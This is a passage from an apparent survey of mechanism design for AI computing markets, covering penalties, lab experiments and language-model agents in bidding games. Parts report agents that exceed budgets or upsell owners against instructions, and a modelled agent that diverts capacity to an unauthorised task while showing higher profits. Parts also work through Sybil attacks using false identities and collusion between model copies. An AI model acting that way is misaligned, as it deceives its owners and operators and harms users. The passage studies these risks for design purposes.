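The proof assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that agents make random mistakes of a known average size. Asking more questions averages out these mistakes, but it would not remove the discrepancies Ford and colleagues found, which persist in the average answers. An operator could at least cancel out a preference for one position by asking each question with the options in both orders.

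### Indivisible jobs and bundles

The proofs assume that marginal cost rises smoothly from the first unit. Computing often has start-up costs, such as the cost of loading a large model into memory before serving any requests. Suppose B must pay 20 dollars before it can supply anything, and its other costs stay the same.

No price then clears the market. Below 8.94 dollars, B cannot recover the 20 dollars and stays off, so users want more than the other agents supply. Above 8.94 dollars, B switches on and the agents supply more than users want. At exactly 8.94 dollars, users want 11.06 units, but the agents supply either 8.24 with B off or 12.71 with B on.

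The supplier mechanism still has equilibria, but they lose the properties that the theorems promise.

| Equilibrium | Price | B's output | B's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B runs | 8.00 | 4 | −4 | 106.0 |
| B stays idle | 11.20 | 0 | 0 | 103.6 |

The planner would run B. In the equilibrium where B runs, it loses 4 dollars and cannot reduce that loss by changing its message, because producing nothing would create a shortage and cost it at least 205 dollars in penalties. B would have been better off not joining the pool, so individual rationality fails. In the other equilibrium, B would profit from selling 5 units at 11.20 dollars, but offering them would create a surplus, and the penalty would exceed the profit. Prices are positive in this equilibrium, but the allocation is not the planner's optimum.

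Jobs that need several resources at once cause a similar problem. Suppose one job needs both a processor and a network slot and is worth 10 dollars, while another agent could use either one alone for a benefit of 6 dollars. The planner would give both resources to the first job. Each resource must cost at least 6 dollars to keep the second agent from buying it, but then the two together cost at least 12 dollars, which is more than the first job is worth.

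In *Real-Time AI Service Economy*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) study how dependencies between AI services affect this problem. A traffic-monitoring agent, for example, might need camera data, a processor near the camera and a large model in a distant data centre. They prove that prices can support the best allocation if the dependencies form a tree or a series-parallel network (stages placed one after another or side by side) and agents buy ready-made packages of services, with at most one package per task. When dependencies cut across one another, such prices may not exist, and finding the best allocation can be computationally intractable.

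Their simulations had 50 agents by default, and prices adjusted over 200 rounds.

| Dependencies | Price volatility under high load | Number of agents at which service broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0 | None up to 60 |
| Series-parallel | 0.112 | About 40 |
| Entangled | 0.273 | 20 to 30 |

Under high load, the entangled system dropped 99.8 percent of tasks, compared with 49 percent for the tree. The series-parallel result shows that prices can fluctuate even when an equilibrium exists, because the adjustment process may not reach it when capacity is nearly full.

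Lovén and colleagues propose intermediaries that manage interdependent parts internally and sell them as packages. In simulation, this reduced price volatility by 70 to 75 percent, mostly by averaging prices over time, which an operator could do without intermediaries. The packages mainly reduced delays, partly because the simulation assumed that an intermediary schedules work more efficiently. The model also assumes that intermediaries have no interests of their own, but a company that controls the only route to a service could charge a monopoly price.

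All agents in the simulations bid truthfully, so the simulations test whether prices can coordinate honest agents, but not whether prices give agents a reason to be honest. The market did no better than a simple rule that gave capacity to the most valuable tasks, and the total values differed by less than 1 percent. The theory also requires an agent's tasks to be independent of one another. This matters for language models because a single spending or token limit for all of an agent's tasks breaks that condition.

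### Whose payoff the agent pursues

A payment rule can only influence an agent that cares about the payments. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and found that each model ranked them consistently. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, judges preferred the work 76.8 percent of the time.

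Although the promised outcomes were not money for the model or its owner, the results suggest that a penalty may affect a language model mainly because it was instructed or trained to maximise profit. If so, the owner's instructions are part of the mechanism, and the operator does not control them.

Agents do not always follow such instructions. In the simulated negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), some buyer agents exceeded their budgets and some seller agents accepted less than the wholesale price. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal agents that recommend more expensive products to owners they infer to be wealthy, even when asked not to. The theorems guarantee individual rationality at equilibrium, but this does not protect the owner of an agent that sells below cost.

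The agent may also weigh risk differently than the proofs assume. Quasi-linear payoffs imply that it judges uncertain outcomes only by their average earnings. But all twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk averse, and the most cautious gave risk nearly four times as much weight as the least cautious. A cautious agent might offer less than the planner wants, to reduce its risk of an imbalance penalty. Owners can partly correct this. Buchanan and Foster trained one small model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and it came very close to both.

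An agent with a goal of its own is harder to correct. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent values both its firm's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task. When useful work becomes more likely to end in a loss, the agent diverts more capacity to the unauthorised task.

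In the pool, such an agent would have much the same effect as B did in the previous section when it pretended to have higher costs. Suppose B wants capacity for a task of its own and sells a unit only if it brings in at least 2 dollars more than it costs. B then sells 3.29 units at 8.57 dollars. Total surplus falls by 0.71 dollars, but the profit on B's sales rises from 16 to 17.37 dollars. Unless the diverted work costs more than this extra profit, B's owner sees higher earnings and has no reason to investigate.

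*A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) considers agents that want to harm others as well as help themselves. In its version of VCG, the agents run the optimisation together, and a central authority takes the median of their submitted results before calculating payments. The supplier mechanism has little protection against such agents. In the earlier example, B proposed 9 dollars instead of 8 and lost 5 dollars by doing so, but took 7 from C and D.

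Agents may also fail to keep their owners' costs private. In tests reported in *Loyal Agents* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58 percent for completing its tasks and 37 percent for leaking information that an opponent could exploit. Leaks matter less here than in bargaining because the mechanism's equilibria are the same whether or not the agents know one another's costs, but leaks help agents that want to collude.

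### Two suppliers acting together

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its message alone. In the corrected four-supplier example, the price is 8.21 dollars. If suppliers 1 and 2 both raise their proposed prices by 0.48 dollars while suppliers 3 and 4 change nothing, the average price rises by 0.24 dollars and demand falls from 5.94 to 5.61 units. Supplier 2 cuts its output from 1.32 to 0.98 units to match, so nobody pays an imbalance penalty.

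| | Supplier 1 before | Supplier 1 after | Supplier 2 before | Supplier 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price received | 8.21 | 8.69 | 8.21 | 8.21 |
| Output | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Revenue | 16.41 | 17.37 | 10.81 | 8.08 |
| Price-gap penalty or rebate | 0 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Cost | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.24 | 3.91 |
| Profit | 8.41 | 9.61 | 4.57 | 3.94 |

Their joint profit rises from 12.99 to 13.55 dollars. Supplier 1 sells at the price supplier 2 proposes, so it earns 0.96 dollars more on its 2 units. Supplier 2 loses 0.40 dollars on the units it no longer sells. It also pays a penalty because its price now differs from supplier 3's, but the mechanism passes that penalty to supplier 1 as a rebate. A price rise of about 0.70 dollars would bring their joint profit to 13.60 dollars.

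Supplier 2 loses 0.63 dollars, so the plan requires either a side payment or a common owner. Suppliers 3 and 4 gain 0.23 and 0.54 dollars, and the users lose 1.77 dollars. These figures cover a single round, and the others might change their messages in the next.

A larger market gives little protection. If there were ten copies of every supplier and ten times the demand, two neighbours who did the same would still gain 0.53 dollars. Their effect on the average price would be a tenth as large, but demand would respond ten times as strongly, so supplier 2 would have to withhold about the same amount.

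The operator could instead pay each supplier the average of all the other suppliers' proposed prices, as Sinha and Anastasopoulos do for a fixed resource. With 40 suppliers, if supplier 1's partner raised its proposed price by 0.48 dollars, supplier 1's price would rise by only about 1 cent. The price conditions would still cancel when added together, but the operator would need a different rebate because every supplier's proposal would affect every price-gap penalty. This change protects against two suppliers working together, but not against an owner that controls a large share of the suppliers.

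Copies of one model may act together even without a common owner. Two copies with similar instructions may reach the same conclusion at the same time, so each one's message is a good predictor of the other's. If all four agents in the computing pool were copies that acted together, they could reach the cartel price of 12.22 dollars without threatening one another. But the roles in the table are unequal, and an agent in supplier 2's position that served its owner would refuse that price unless compensated. A later section describes experiments on whether language models collude in practice.

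### False identities

A supplier can also create its own partner through a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as several. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) explains that classical mechanism design treats each reported identity as a separate agent. Software agents can easily carry out a Sybil attack wherever opening an account takes only a few commands.

Suppose supplier 4 registers a small part of its capacity under a second name, which takes the next place in the ring. It proposes 9.21 dollars under both names. Under the first name, it sells 1.06 units at the price proposed under the second. Under the second name, it sells nothing and pays a penalty of 1 dollar, which it gets back as a rebate under the first. If the others keep their equilibrium messages, this raises supplier 4's profit from 2.57 to about 3.35 dollars, or by 30 percent, without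 an accomplice or a side payment.

Other mechanisms have the same weakness. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) gives an example of an auction that rewards buyers for inviting others. An honest buyer gains nothing, but a buyer that invents a second buyer with a bid of 0.9 collects a reward of 0.8, and the winner's payment rises from 0.1 to 0.9. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists studies of false names in auctions, voting and file-sharing networks, among other settings.

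The operator could arrange the ring at random, so that two particular names among 40 would be neighbours only about 5 percent of the time. But an owner with ten of the 40 names would have at least two neighbouring ones about 95 percent of the time. A fee for each name would also help, since supplier 4 would gain nothing from a second name that cost more than 0.78 dollars a round. Honest suppliers would have to pay the fee too, and one that expected to sell nothing would leave. If the operator tied each account to a verified machine, it would also have to verify who owns the machines, because supplier 4 could still have used two names if it owned two machines.

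Some designs resist false names by construction. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) studies clinching auctions, where bidders secure units gradually as the price rises. Lovén and colleagues recommend one such auction for some computing markets. The 2026 paper presents a version for automated market makers, programs that trade on blockchains. AI proved the researchers' conjecture that this version keeps bidders honest even when they can use false names.

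Resistance to false names can conflict with other goals. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) examines a simple auction that divides work among suppliers with private costs and pays each one its bid. A supplier that bids at least its true cost cannot lose money, whatever the others do, so the auction is safe for agents that misjudge their rivals. But it is not Sybil-proof, meaning that a supplier can sometimes gain by bidding under false names.

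### Public demand and capacities

The supplier mechanism also assumes that capacities and demand are public knowledge. Public capacities matter less to the proof, which requires only that suppliers respect their own limits. But if capacities were private, an agent could promise computing that it does not have, and the mechanism assumes that suppliers deliver whatever they propose.

An error about demand changes the equilibrium itself, because the imbalance penalty compares supply with the operator's demand function. Suppose the operator believes that the first unit in the pool is worth 22 dollars to users, but it is worth 20. The agents then settle at a price of 9.14 dollars and produce 12.86 units, but users buy only 10.86 units at that price. If the extra 2 units go to waste, total surplus falls from 126 to about 109 dollars, a much larger loss than those from B's misjudged costs.

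Demand from AI agents may be especially hard to predict. The variation in token use that Bai and colleagues measured affects buyers as well as suppliers, because an agent that doesn't know how much computing a task needs cannot say how much it wants to buy. An operator could re-estimate demand from past sales, but users who noticed this would have a reason to change their purchases to influence the estimate.

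### Keeping the outcome acceptable after a deviation

Agents will not always play their equilibrium messages, so a designer can also limit what happens when they don't. In *Safe Implementation*, Gavan and Penta have the designer specify which outcomes are acceptable in each situation. Every equilibrium must give the planner's choice, and the outcome must remain acceptable if up to k agents deviate, where the designer chooses k. The deviations may come from mistakes, unusual preferences or deliberate sabotage.

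The supplier mechanism fails this test even for k = 1 if "acceptable" means that one agent's mistake never costs an idle agent money. If B supplied 3 units instead of 4, every agent in the pool would pay an imbalance penalty of $64, including D, which sells nothing. The operator could divide the penalty by 100 without changing the positive-price equilibrium, and D would then pay 64 cents. But a weaker penalty gives agents less reason to correct a shortage.

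Safety is hard to guarantee in general because it limits the punishments a designer can use. Gavan and Penta describe a regulator that wants to open three national markets to competition when demand is high. To stop the firms from colluding to keep their monopolies, it has to threaten an outcome in which one of them goes bankrupt. If bankruptcy is unacceptable when demand is low, the regulator cannot use the threat at all, because a single deviation at low demand could trigger it. So it has to leave the monopolies in place even when demand is high.

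They prove that some plausible safety requirements are impossible to meet when agents' preferences can take almost any form, whatever equilibrium concept the designer uses. In some economic settings with more restricted preferences, the designer can require safety while giving up little or nothing. But their positive results for Nash equilibrium assume that the agents know one another's preferences, so those results do not directly cover a pool in which costs are private.

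## Laboratory tests with human participants

Economists have used human participants to test several mechanisms that have efficient Nash equilibria. Participants adjust by trial and error rather than computing an equilibrium in advance. The experimenter privately tells each participant what every outcome is worth to them and pays them accordingly. Participants don't know one another's values, but the experimenter does, and can therefore measure how close a group comes to the planner's optimum.

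Most of the tests concern a public good, which everyone in the group receives in the same amount, whoever pays for it. Participants are tempted to let others pay, whereas suppliers in the computing pool are tempted to withhold output. The main experiments used groups of three to five people whose values never changed. They can show which equilibria people reach by ordinary adjustment in steady conditions, but none used the supplier mechanism, and they cannot show how it would work with 40 suppliers or changing costs.

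Without a mechanism, people soon stop contributing. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) describes an early experiment in which payoffs fell from 50 percent of the maximum in the first round to 9 percent by the fifth.

### The strength of the penalty

In the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, each of n participants proposes an addition xᵢ to the public good, which may be negative. The group receives the total X at a cost of q per unit, and participant i pays

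qX/n + (γ/2) · [((n − 1)/n) · (xᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ²],

where μᵢ is the average of the others' proposals and σᵢ² is their variance. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for differing from the others. The last term is a rebate that participant i cannot influence, and it balances the budget for every set of messages. The designer chooses γ, the strength of the penalty.

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, compared a γ of 1 with a γ of 100. Four groups of five students played about 25 rounds with each and were paid for every round. In earlier tests of similar mechanisms, participants earned money only once they all agreed, so their proposals before then cost them nothing. The optimum was 5 units, and payoffs were in an experimental currency called francs.

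| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for differing from the others' average by one unit | 0.4 francs | 40 francs |
| Choices that matched the equilibrium | 38% | 80% |
| Choices that were best responses to the previous round | 40% | 80% |
| Rounds with the optimal total | 28% | 47% |
| Average efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |

With the weak penalty, many mistakes had almost no effect on a student's earnings. In one role, the equilibrium proposal was −1, but −2 often paid exactly the same after rounding, and students chose −2 slightly more often. The strong penalty also prevented overshooting. If the other four members each proposed one unit more, the student in role 4 did best by proposing 3.1 units less under the weak penalty, but 0.8 units more under the strong one. Efficiency differed less than individual behaviour because the penalties only move money between participants.

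Healy shows that if participant i values X units at AᵢX − BᵢX², best-response play is sure to converge when γ exceeds n(n − 2)/(n − 1) times the largest Bᵢ. For Chen and Plott's groups this threshold is 6.75. One of their penalties was well below it and the other far above. To calculate the threshold, a designer has to know how quickly marginal values can fall, much as the designer of a contractive mechanism does.

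A penalty can also be too strong. Chen and Plott show that as γ grows without limit, each participant's best response is to copy the others' average. The group then converges to the average of its first proposals, whatever that is. Healy and Mathevet cite a proof by Muench and Walker that, as the group grows, the mechanism either becomes highly unstable or gives participants almost no reason to prefer their equilibrium message to others.

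A strong penalty also doesn't make the mechanism individually rational. In Chen and Plott's experiment, one student lost 1 franc for each unit of the good. At the strong-penalty equilibrium, that student would lose 5 francs from the good and also pay about 5 francs towards it. The experimenters gave everyone a starting sum to cover such losses.

Mark Walker's 1981 mechanism avoids this problem. Participants again name additions to the total, but each pays a personal price per unit, equal to an even share of the cost plus the difference between two neighbours' messages. The budget always balances, and at equilibrium nobody is worse off than they would be without the good. Chen and Tang (1998), in *Learning and Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, compared it with the Groves-Ledyard mechanism at both penalties, running seven groups for 100 rounds in each case. The strong-penalty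 version performed best and Walker's mechanism worst, even though Walker's has better equilibrium properties. In Walker's mechanism, small departures from equilibrium reduce a participant's payoff only slightly, and each participant tries to fully offset any change in the others' messages.

Chen and Tang also found that reinforcement rules, in which people repeat choices that have earned them high payoffs, predicted behavior better than a form of fictitious play. This makes the result more relevant to reinforcement learners than a test of best responses alone would be.

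Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004) tested a simpler rule that rewards or penalises people for deviating from the others' average contribution. The rule raised contributions, and their average level was close to what theory predicted. A second mechanism, which let participants subsidise one another's contributions, also raised contributions, but less predictably.

### Five mechanisms side by side

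Healy's experiment is the broadest of these comparisons. He tested five mechanisms on students at the California Institute of Technology, with four groups of five for each mechanism. Each group stayed together for 50 periods, and typical participants earned 40 to 50 cents per decision. Every group had the same five sets of values, and the optimum was 4.81 units. Participants could enter hypothetical messages into a calculator that showed what they would earn, so they could find a best response without computing it themselves. An AI agent could find its best response this way only if it knew its own costs.

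| Mechanism | What a participant pays | Units at equilibrium | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | The cost of what it adds | 1 | Came close to equilibrium and provided too little |
| Proportional tax | An equal share of the cost | 6 | Did not settle and provided too much |
| Groves-Ledyard, γ = 100 | An equal share, plus the penalty | 4.81 | Came close to equilibrium |
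| Walker | A personal price set by neighbours' messages | 4.81 | Did not settle, and the amount varied widely |
| VCG | An equal share, plus a charge for its effect on the others | 4.81 | Provided close to the optimum, often with false reports |

VCG was the most efficient mechanism, followed by Groves-Ledyard. Healy's measure of efficiency includes the money participants started with, so a group that built nothing would still score 71 percent. Walker's mechanism did not score significantly above 71 percent in 38 of the 50 periods, and scored significantly below it in four. Of the five mechanisms, only Walker's both produces an efficient amount at equilibrium and guarantees that nobody loses by taking part.

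The ranking depends partly on the values Healy chose. VCG collects more than the public good costs, and he counted the excess as waste. With his values, the waste at the truthful equilibrium was less than 1 percent, far smaller than VCG's imbalance in the computing pool. Healy warns that if the equilibrium had been less efficient, participants might also have told the truth less often.

To explain the differences, Healy tested whether each message was better predicted by the Nash equilibrium or by a best response to the average of the others' messages in recent periods. Averaging over the last five periods gave the best predictions, and using only the last period was clearly worse. In the four mechanisms other than VCG, the best-response model was more accurate overall. For one role in Walker's mechanism, 41 comparisons had enough statistical power to separate the two predictions, and 39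 favoured the best-response model. In the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, play converged so quickly that the predictions were usually too close to separate.

The same model explains in which mechanisms participants' messages settled. In the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, with Healy's values and a γ of 100, a participant whose four partners each raise their message by one unit wants to raise their own message by less than 0.9 units. In Walker's mechanism, the same change makes a participant want to lower their message by four units.

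The results also support the usual argument for Nash equilibrium, which is that people stop adjusting when they reach it. In the mechanisms other than VCG, there were 754 cases in which a participant sent the same message for six periods in a row, and in about three-quarters of them it was an equilibrium message. But only one of the 20 groups settled exactly, repeating the same set of messages throughout the last ten periods.

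### False reports under VCG

That group was playing VCG. Participants reported two numbers that described their value for the public good. Truth-telling was a dominant strategy, but only 54 percent of reports were fully truthful, rising to 59 percent in the last ten periods. Three of the 20 participants never made a fully truthful report, and none of the 200 group decisions had fully truthful reports from all five members.

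Most of the false reports followed a pattern. Under VCG, a truthful report is always optimal, but other reports can be optimal too. A false report earns a participant exactly as much as a truthful one if it leads to the same amount of the public good. Healy calculated the line of such reports for each participant, given the others' recent reports. Half of the false reports lay within 1.3 degrees of this line, measured as an angle from the truthful report. In the last 12 periods, 94 percent of the groups' sets of reports were approximate equilibria, in which no participant could gain more than 5 francs by changing their report, compared with typical earnings of over 300 francs per period.

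Healy and Mathevet cite this experiment as a case of people settling on undesirable equilibria, but the amount provided was usually close to the optimum. This is because a best response under the mechanism, truthful or not, gives the participant's true marginal value at the amount the group receives. So if everyone plays a best response, the true marginal values add up to the cost of one more unit, which is the condition for the planner's optimum.

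False reports are more dangerous when the decision is yes or no. Suppose a project would harm one person by 6 dollars and benefit another by 4, so the planner would reject it. If the first person reports a harm of 1 dollar and the second reports a benefit of 10, the project goes ahead. The first would have to pay 10 dollars to prevent a harm of 6, and the second pays 1 dollar for a benefit of 4, so neither has a reason to change their report. This is an equilibrium, even though the project does 2 dollars more harm than good.

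People often misreport in such settings. Healy describes a test of yes-or-no projects by Attiyeh and colleagues in which only 10 percent of reports were truthful. In a later study, giving participants a payoff table raised truthful reporting to 47 percent. Cason and colleagues found that only half of their pairs played the truthful equilibrium for a yes-or-no project. When the pairs instead chose an amount and had only one number to report, any lie cost them money, and 81 percent told the truth. Agents that learn from their payoffs might also be more truthful when every lie lowers their payoff, because they have no reason to learn to avoid a lie that pays as much as the truth.

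### Losses before equilibrium

A strong penalty can bring people closer to equilibrium but leave them worse off. In *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) compared Walker's own mechanism with later designs by Kim and by Chen (2002). Nine groups of three students played each mechanism for 40 rounds. The largest possible surplus from the public good was 243 experimental dollars per round.

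In Kim's and Chen's mechanisms, participants report a second number, a prediction of the total amount, and pay a penalty if it is wrong. Chen's mechanism has stronger penalties and also charges participants for other people's errors. Suppose a group of three is at equilibrium except that one member's prediction is one unit too high. That member pays half a dollar for the error under both mechanisms. Each of the other two pays 3 dollars more under Kim's mechanism and 67 dollars more under Chen's, mostly because the prediction affects the price they pay.

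| Final 20 rounds | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible surplus from the public good | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Participants worse off than without the mechanism | About 30% | About 5% | About 40% |
| Average budget imbalance, in experimental dollars | 0 | 48 | 971 |

The groups using Chen's mechanism came closest to their equilibrium messages. But the gap between the taxes collected and the cost of the good averaged about five times the surplus the good created. When taxes exceeded the cost, participants lost the difference, and when taxes fell short, someone outside the group would have had to pay the rest. The errors persisted with practice, and neither Kim's nor Chen's groups clearly improved in the last ten rounds.

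Van Essen and colleagues also tried the weakest penalties that kept Chen's mechanism supermodular, which makes it stable in theory. Groups stayed further from equilibrium under these penalties, and the imbalance still exceeded 243 dollars in 68 percent of cases.

Chen had recommended supermodularity after reviewing earlier experiments, because the mechanisms that had it were exactly the ones that converged. *Dynamic Stability of Nash-Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* (Chen, 2005) states that Kim's mechanism is not supermodular, yet in the later experiment Kim's groups still moved towards equilibrium, with far smaller losses. Healy and Mathevet report a similar result for a contractive mechanism by Van Essen, which outperformed Chen's because its penalties and budget imbalances were smaller.

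In the supplier mechanism, one agent's mistake also causes losses for others, though smaller ones. An operator who strengthened the imbalance penalty to speed up learning would increase these losses.

### A mechanism that people did not learn

Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, explain that such a mechanism can in theory make almost any desired outcome the only one consistent with rational play. It divides a decision into many small pieces and fines whoever first departs from the designer's preferred choice. The fine is larger than anything a player could gain on one piece, so nobody should depart on the first piece. Once everyone knows that, nobody should depart on the second, and so on to the last.

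Sefton and Yavaş tested a mechanism in two simple coordination games. Each game had one equilibrium that players would naturally choose, and the mechanism was supposed to move them to the other. According to Healy and Mathevet, participants made no progress towards that other equilibrium in 14 periods.

Fourteen periods is a short test, but Chen and Plott's groups needed only about 25 paid rounds to play their equilibrium messages 80 percent of the time under the strong penalty. Those participants could do well by responding to the others' recent play. In the Abreu-Matsushima mechanism, a player who responds to recent play has little reason to comply on the later pieces while others still depart on earlier ones, so the group has to abandon its old choices one piece at a time.

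## Language-model agents in resource-sharing games

A language-model agent plays a game from written instructions instead of a fixed learning rule. Researchers describe the rules, the agent's payoff and the results of earlier rounds in a text prompt, and the model replies with a bid, a quantity or a choice of route. The agent's preferences in these experiments depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the payoff function, whereas in a proof the payoff function alone determines them.

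### Bids and quantities over repeated rounds

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro play the Kelly game, where shares are proportional to bids, and a quantity game, where the total quantity sets the price. Each agent ran in its own session, and a coordinating program collected the actions and returned the results, so no agent could read another's reasoning.

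In the two-agent Kelly game, each agent values the whole resource at 2 dollars, and both bid 0.5 dollars in the Nash equilibrium. In the quantity game, an agent that chooses x earns x(15 − X), where X is the total, and both choose 5 in equilibrium. When the prompt asked agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they played best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium.

When the agents were instead prompted to maximize total profit over several rounds, they changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first moves. When the prompt gave no time horizon, play became unstable and varied a lot from one model to another.

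The agents cooperated under a third prompt, which pointed out that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, shares would stay the same and costs would fall. They cut their bids from 0.5 towards 0.1, the level at which each earns $0.90 instead of $0.50. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while its rival still bid 0.2, and it kept its bid there because it was already earning $0.57. In the quantity game, both agents cut their quantities from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds, which raised their profits from 25 to 28.1 each.

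Neither outcome is an equilibrium of a single round. Against a rival that bids 0.1, an agent could bid about 0.35 and earn 1.21 dollars. To see what sustained the restraint, Yao and colleagues took control of one agent in the quantity game and set its quantity to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The Gemini agent raised its quantity to 5. When they cut the controlled agent's quantity to 2.5, the Gemini agent returned to 3.75. Cooperation also broke down without interference near the end of the game. One agent chose 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent chose 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

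The cooperative prompt already contained most of this strategy, but not defecting near the end. It set the goal of a low-bid state, suggested a bid well below the equilibrium as a signal, and instructed agents to match low bids and punish exploitation with a high bid in the next round. Yao and colleagues print this prompt only for the Kelly game. The experiment shows that Gemini can carry out an unspoken agreement once someone has described it. It is weak evidence that the agents would find one unaided, since the multi-round prompt without these instructions produced only slow changes. A later section covers experiments on price collusion.

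### When agents see only the total

In larger groups, the agents cooperated if they could see every other agent's action. When they saw only the sum of all actions, they behaved erratically and did not approach the cooperative payoffs. Yet in both games, an agent's profit depends only on its own action and the sum of the others' actions, so seeing the overall sum is enough to calculate a best response. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness and are not entirely rational.

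Another explanation is that the agents were trying to cooperate but lacked the information they needed. Those that saw only the total did not know the size of the group, so they could not work out their share of the most profitable joint total, which is 7.5 units in the quantity game. They also could not tell whether a higher total came from one large deviation or several small ones. Giving agents only the total along with the single-round prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

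The difference matters because many of the mechanisms in earlier sections show agents only a price or a total. If erratic play comes from failed attempts to cooperate, withholding individual bids might make collusion harder without harming agents that play best responses. But if models need to see individual actions to play sensibly, withholding them would stop the models from reaching the equilibrium.

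### A payoff function that includes the others

To describe the agents' behaviour, Yao and colleagues suppose that agent i acts as if it were maximising

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ · (the sum of the others' estimated payoffs) − (γᵢ/2) · (the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the others),

where πᵢ is its own payoff and xᵢ its action. The weight θ measures its concern for the others, and γ measures its dislike of unequal actions. With both weights at zero, the agent is the self-interested one that the proofs assume. With θ = 1 and γ = 0, it maximises the group's total payoff.

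In the two-agent quantity game, setting the slope of V to zero gives

15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θ₁x₂ − γ₁(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

If agent 1 chooses 4, agent 2 chooses 5, and γ₁ is zero, then θ₁ = (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. Yao and colleagues repeat this calculation for each round and describe θ's rise from 0 to 1 as growing trust.

The data don't fully support this interpretation. Each round gives one equation for two unknown weights, so estimating either weight requires an assumption about the other. Agent 1's fitted θ rose from 0.5 to 0.875 to 1 over rounds 3, 4 and 5, although it chose 3.75 each time and only its rival's quantity changed. The fit assigns a γ of 1 to the retaliatory choice of 5 because the best response would have been 4.69. But 5 is also the Nash equilibrium quantity, and an agent might return to it without disliking inequality. Yao and colleagues' proposed rule for updating θ multiplies by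 the share of rounds remaining, so it cannot produce the value of 1 that they fitted in round 5.

Any concern for other agents undermines the theorems, because they find the equilibrium by setting the slope of each agent's own payoff to zero. In the computing pool from earlier sections, supplier A sells 6 units at the price B proposes. Suppose B gives the other suppliers' payoffs half the weight of its own, and everyone starts at the planner's optimum. If B keeps its quantity at 4, it does best to propose about 8.14 dollars instead of 8, because the extra revenue for A outweighs the small penalties. The planner's optimum is therefore no longer an equilibrium. A preference for equal actions would also conflict with the planner's optimum, in which the four suppliers provide 6, 4, 2 and 0 units.

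The agents also had to guess one another's payoffs, and they usually assumed that the others shared their values. They still chose similar quantities when their values differed slightly, but switched abruptly to near-best responses when the gap was large. A pool of very different agents may therefore fit the theorems better than a pool of identical ones. Yao and colleagues do not state how large the gap had to be to cause the switch.

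*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) models how language models play games, using a payoff function that includes the agent's own payoff, the others' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes. The model also allows for limited planning and random errors, because an agent may cooperate out of concern for others, in the hope of a return favour, or because it misjudges its opponent. It was tested in three games about public goods, collective risk and a shared resource. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires did not consistently predict how the language models played, but a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Designers are therefore better off inferring a language-model agent's preferences from its play than from questionnaires.

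### Who gains from lower bids

Yao and colleagues call the cooperative outcome the social optimum, which they define as the highest sum of the agents' payoffs after payments. This sum counts every dollar an agent pays as a loss, even though the resource owner receives it. In the planner's problem, payments cancel.

The totals below use the planner's accounting for their games and for the earlier example in which two agents value the resource at 2 dollars and 1 dollar. The figures for the quantity game are the same whether the agents are sellers without costs who face buyers, or buyers who face a seller with rising costs.

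| Game | Actions | Agents' payoffs | Gain to the owner or other side | Total | Planner's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, values 2 and 2 | Nash bids, 0.5 each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | 0.1 each | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Kelly, values 2 and 1 | Nash bids, 0.44 and 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| | 0.1 each | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Quantity game | Nash quantities, 5 each | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 112.5 |
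| | 3.75 each | 56.3 | 28.1 | 84.4 | 112.5 |

In the Kelly game that Yao and colleagues ran, both agents valued the resource equally, so every division of it was worth 2 dollars in total and the Nash equilibrium was already efficient. Cooperating by bidding less therefore added no value and only moved 80 cents from the owner to the agents.

If the agents value the resource differently, cooperation can make the allocation worse. When both agents scale down their bids by the same factor, their shares and the total value stay the same. But the agents were also prompted to match a low bid, and equal bids give half of the resource to the agent that values it less. Both agents are better off than at the Nash equilibrium, but the total value falls from 1.67 to 1.50 dollars. With values this far apart, Gemini agents might have stopped matching. In the quantity game, the agents form a successful cartel,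 and the total falls from 89 to 75 percent of the planner's optimum.

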